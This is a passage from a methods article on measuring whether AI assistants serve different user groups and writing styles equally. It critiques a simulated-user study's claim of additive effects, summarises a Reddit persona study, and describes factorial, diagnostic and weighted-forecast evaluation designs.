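| Vague | 54.8 | 39.1 | 36.5 | 15.7 | 18.3 |

They conclude that the effects of persona and phrasing add up. That is roughly true of the budget-conscious users, whose gap hardly changes. But when requests are vague, the gap between tech-savvy and error-prone users grows from 10.9 to 18.3 points, and from 0.49 to 0.75 on the logit scale. If the effects had added up, error-prone users with vague requests would have scored about 44 instead of 36.5.

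The number of conversations in each cell isn't published, so readers can't tell whether this 7.4-point interaction is real. With about 640 independent conversations per cell, it would just reach statistical significance. The main set of 49,331 conversations would provide about 1,500 per cell if divided evenly among eight profiles and four kinds of phrasing. But the guaranteed minimum is only 400 per profile, or 100 per cell if split evenly, which would be far too few. Until the cell counts are known, the evidence supports neither the claim that the effects are additive nor a firm claim that they aren't.

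Khedar and colleagues also take additive effects as confirmation that the two controls are "genuinely orthogonal". This confuses orthogonality with the absence of interaction. Factors are orthogonal when the evaluator varies them independently, whatever the results are. Orthogonal factors can still interact, and a crossed design is useful because it can reveal those interactions.

The system can't yet connect groups with styles. The published comparisons are between profiles, situations and kinds of phrasing, but not between ages or countries. Age is also drawn independently of digital literacy and the other traits. This would help to separate the effects of age from those of the other traits, but the simulated population doesn't reproduce any real link between them. The effects of the twelve traits are hard to separate because each profile sets all twelve together. Eight profiles allow at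 most seven comparisons, and the random variation around each profile adds only a little more. Khedar and colleagues say they haven't yet had people judge whether the simulated users are realistic, so there is no basis for their claim that the scores reproduce real-world difficulty.

### Crossing writing style with age and gender

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) separated style from demographics more cleanly when simulating people commenting on Reddit posts. The researchers first sorted real users into types by demographics, personality and language together. These types differed mainly in who the people were rather than how they wrote, so the researchers removed age, gender and personality from the sorting.

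The researchers used 26 measures of language, plus the number of comments each user had posted, to find 17 writing styles across four subject areas. In technology, for example, one group wrote long explanations, another told personal stories about solving a problem, and a third wrote very short replies full of internet slang. The researchers combined every style with two age groups and two genders to make 68 personas. Each persona also included five real comments in its style.

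Because every style occurs equally often with each age and gender, the researchers could change the mix of ages and genders without changing the mix of styles. Women wrote only about 3% of the technology comments in the original data, but in one condition female personas wrote 80% of the simulated ones. The range of ideas was no wider than before, although the subjects seemed to shift towards matters such as usability and caregiving.

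Chakraborty and colleagues also tested what each part of the persona contributed. They compared the topics of simulated comments with those of real people of the same age, gender and style, on a scale where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.1558 with the full persona, 0.1615 with style alone and 0.1626 with demographics alone. The full persona's advantage over either part alone was small and not statistically significant at the 5% level, so there is little reason to expect much from adding a demographic label to a well-described style.

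Two features of this study are worth avoiding in an evaluation. A program guessed the gender of most of the Reddit users from their writing, so the "female" group partly reflects a style. The instructions also hold style fixed, but trait leakage could still make the text differ by age or gender, so the evaluator should check the transcripts.

### Finding the cause of a known gap

When an evaluator already has conversations from a group that gets worse service, the most direct combined design starts with those people's own messages. For example, an evaluator could take the first messages from customers who asked for refunds and vary the name on the account, the wording, and whether the message includes facts that the customer left out. Changing the name tests the cue route, rewording the same facts tests the language route, and adding facts tests part of the content route. Crossing the three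 changes gives eight versions of every message, so the evaluator can also see how the changes interact, such as whether the name matters only when the wording is vague.

The same simulated user, with the same goal and instructions, must continue the conversation in all eight versions. Someone from the group should check the rewritten messages, since a careless rewrite can change the request. This design can't explain problems that begin later, such as customers giving up after a third question.

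### Weighting results to match real customers

To forecast average service, an evaluator needs to know how common each combination of group and style is among the people who will use the assistant. The forecast is then a weighted average:

average service = Σ share of customers in a cell × score in that cell

If 70% of a shop's customers belong to group A and 30% to group B, the forecast is 0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 75, or 81.3 refunds per 100. Averaging the clear and vague scores equally would give 75.

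The shop has to ask a sample of customers which group they belong to, besides having readers label the style of real conversations. The resulting shares are uncertain. If readers label 200 conversations from group B and find that half are clear, the true share could be about 7 points higher or lower, which alone makes the forecast for group B uncertain by about 2 refunds per 100.

It is usually better to run the same number of conversations in every cell and apply the weights afterwards. Rare combinations then get enough conversations for a useful estimate, and the shop can update the forecast when its mix of customers changes. Chakraborty and colleagues had to change the mix within the simulation because their participants replied to one another. Customers who each talk to an assistant alone don't influence each other in this way.

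### Which design for which question?

| Purpose | Design | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness audit: does any group get worse service? | Recruit people from each group and give everyone the same tasks, in their own words | Each group's unadjusted score, sample size and interval, and how people were recruited. Any adjusted gap goes beside the unadjusted one |
| Robustness test: does the assistant cope with different ways of talking? | Simulated users in a factorial style design, with the same facts | The score for each style, including the worst, and checks that the users talked as specified. No claims about groups |
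| Diagnosis: why does a group get worse service? | Cross cues, wording and facts, starting from that group's real messages | The effect of each change, their interactions and intervals, with examples of the rewritten messages |
| Forecast: how good will average service be? | Scores for each combination of group and style, weighted to match the customers | The source and date of the weights, the uncertainty they add, and the forecast under other plausible weights |

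A company that can afford only one of these should choose based on the decision it faces. If it is selecting an assistant and has no reason to suspect a problem with any group, the robustness test costs less and reveals specific weaknesses. If customers from one group are already complaining, or the service is essential, the audit should come first. A diagnosis is worth doing only once there is a gap to explain.

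Evaluators with no budget for recruiting people and no real conversations can still run the robustness test and calculate how large a group gap its results could produce. If vagueness changes the refund rate by 30 percentage points, two groups whose shares of vague writers differ by 10 percentage points would differ by 3 refunds per 100. If the gap is negligible even with a high guess for the difference in shares, that style is unlikely to be a serious source of unfairness between the two groups. The calculation doesn't cover styles left out of the test, or the cue and content routes.
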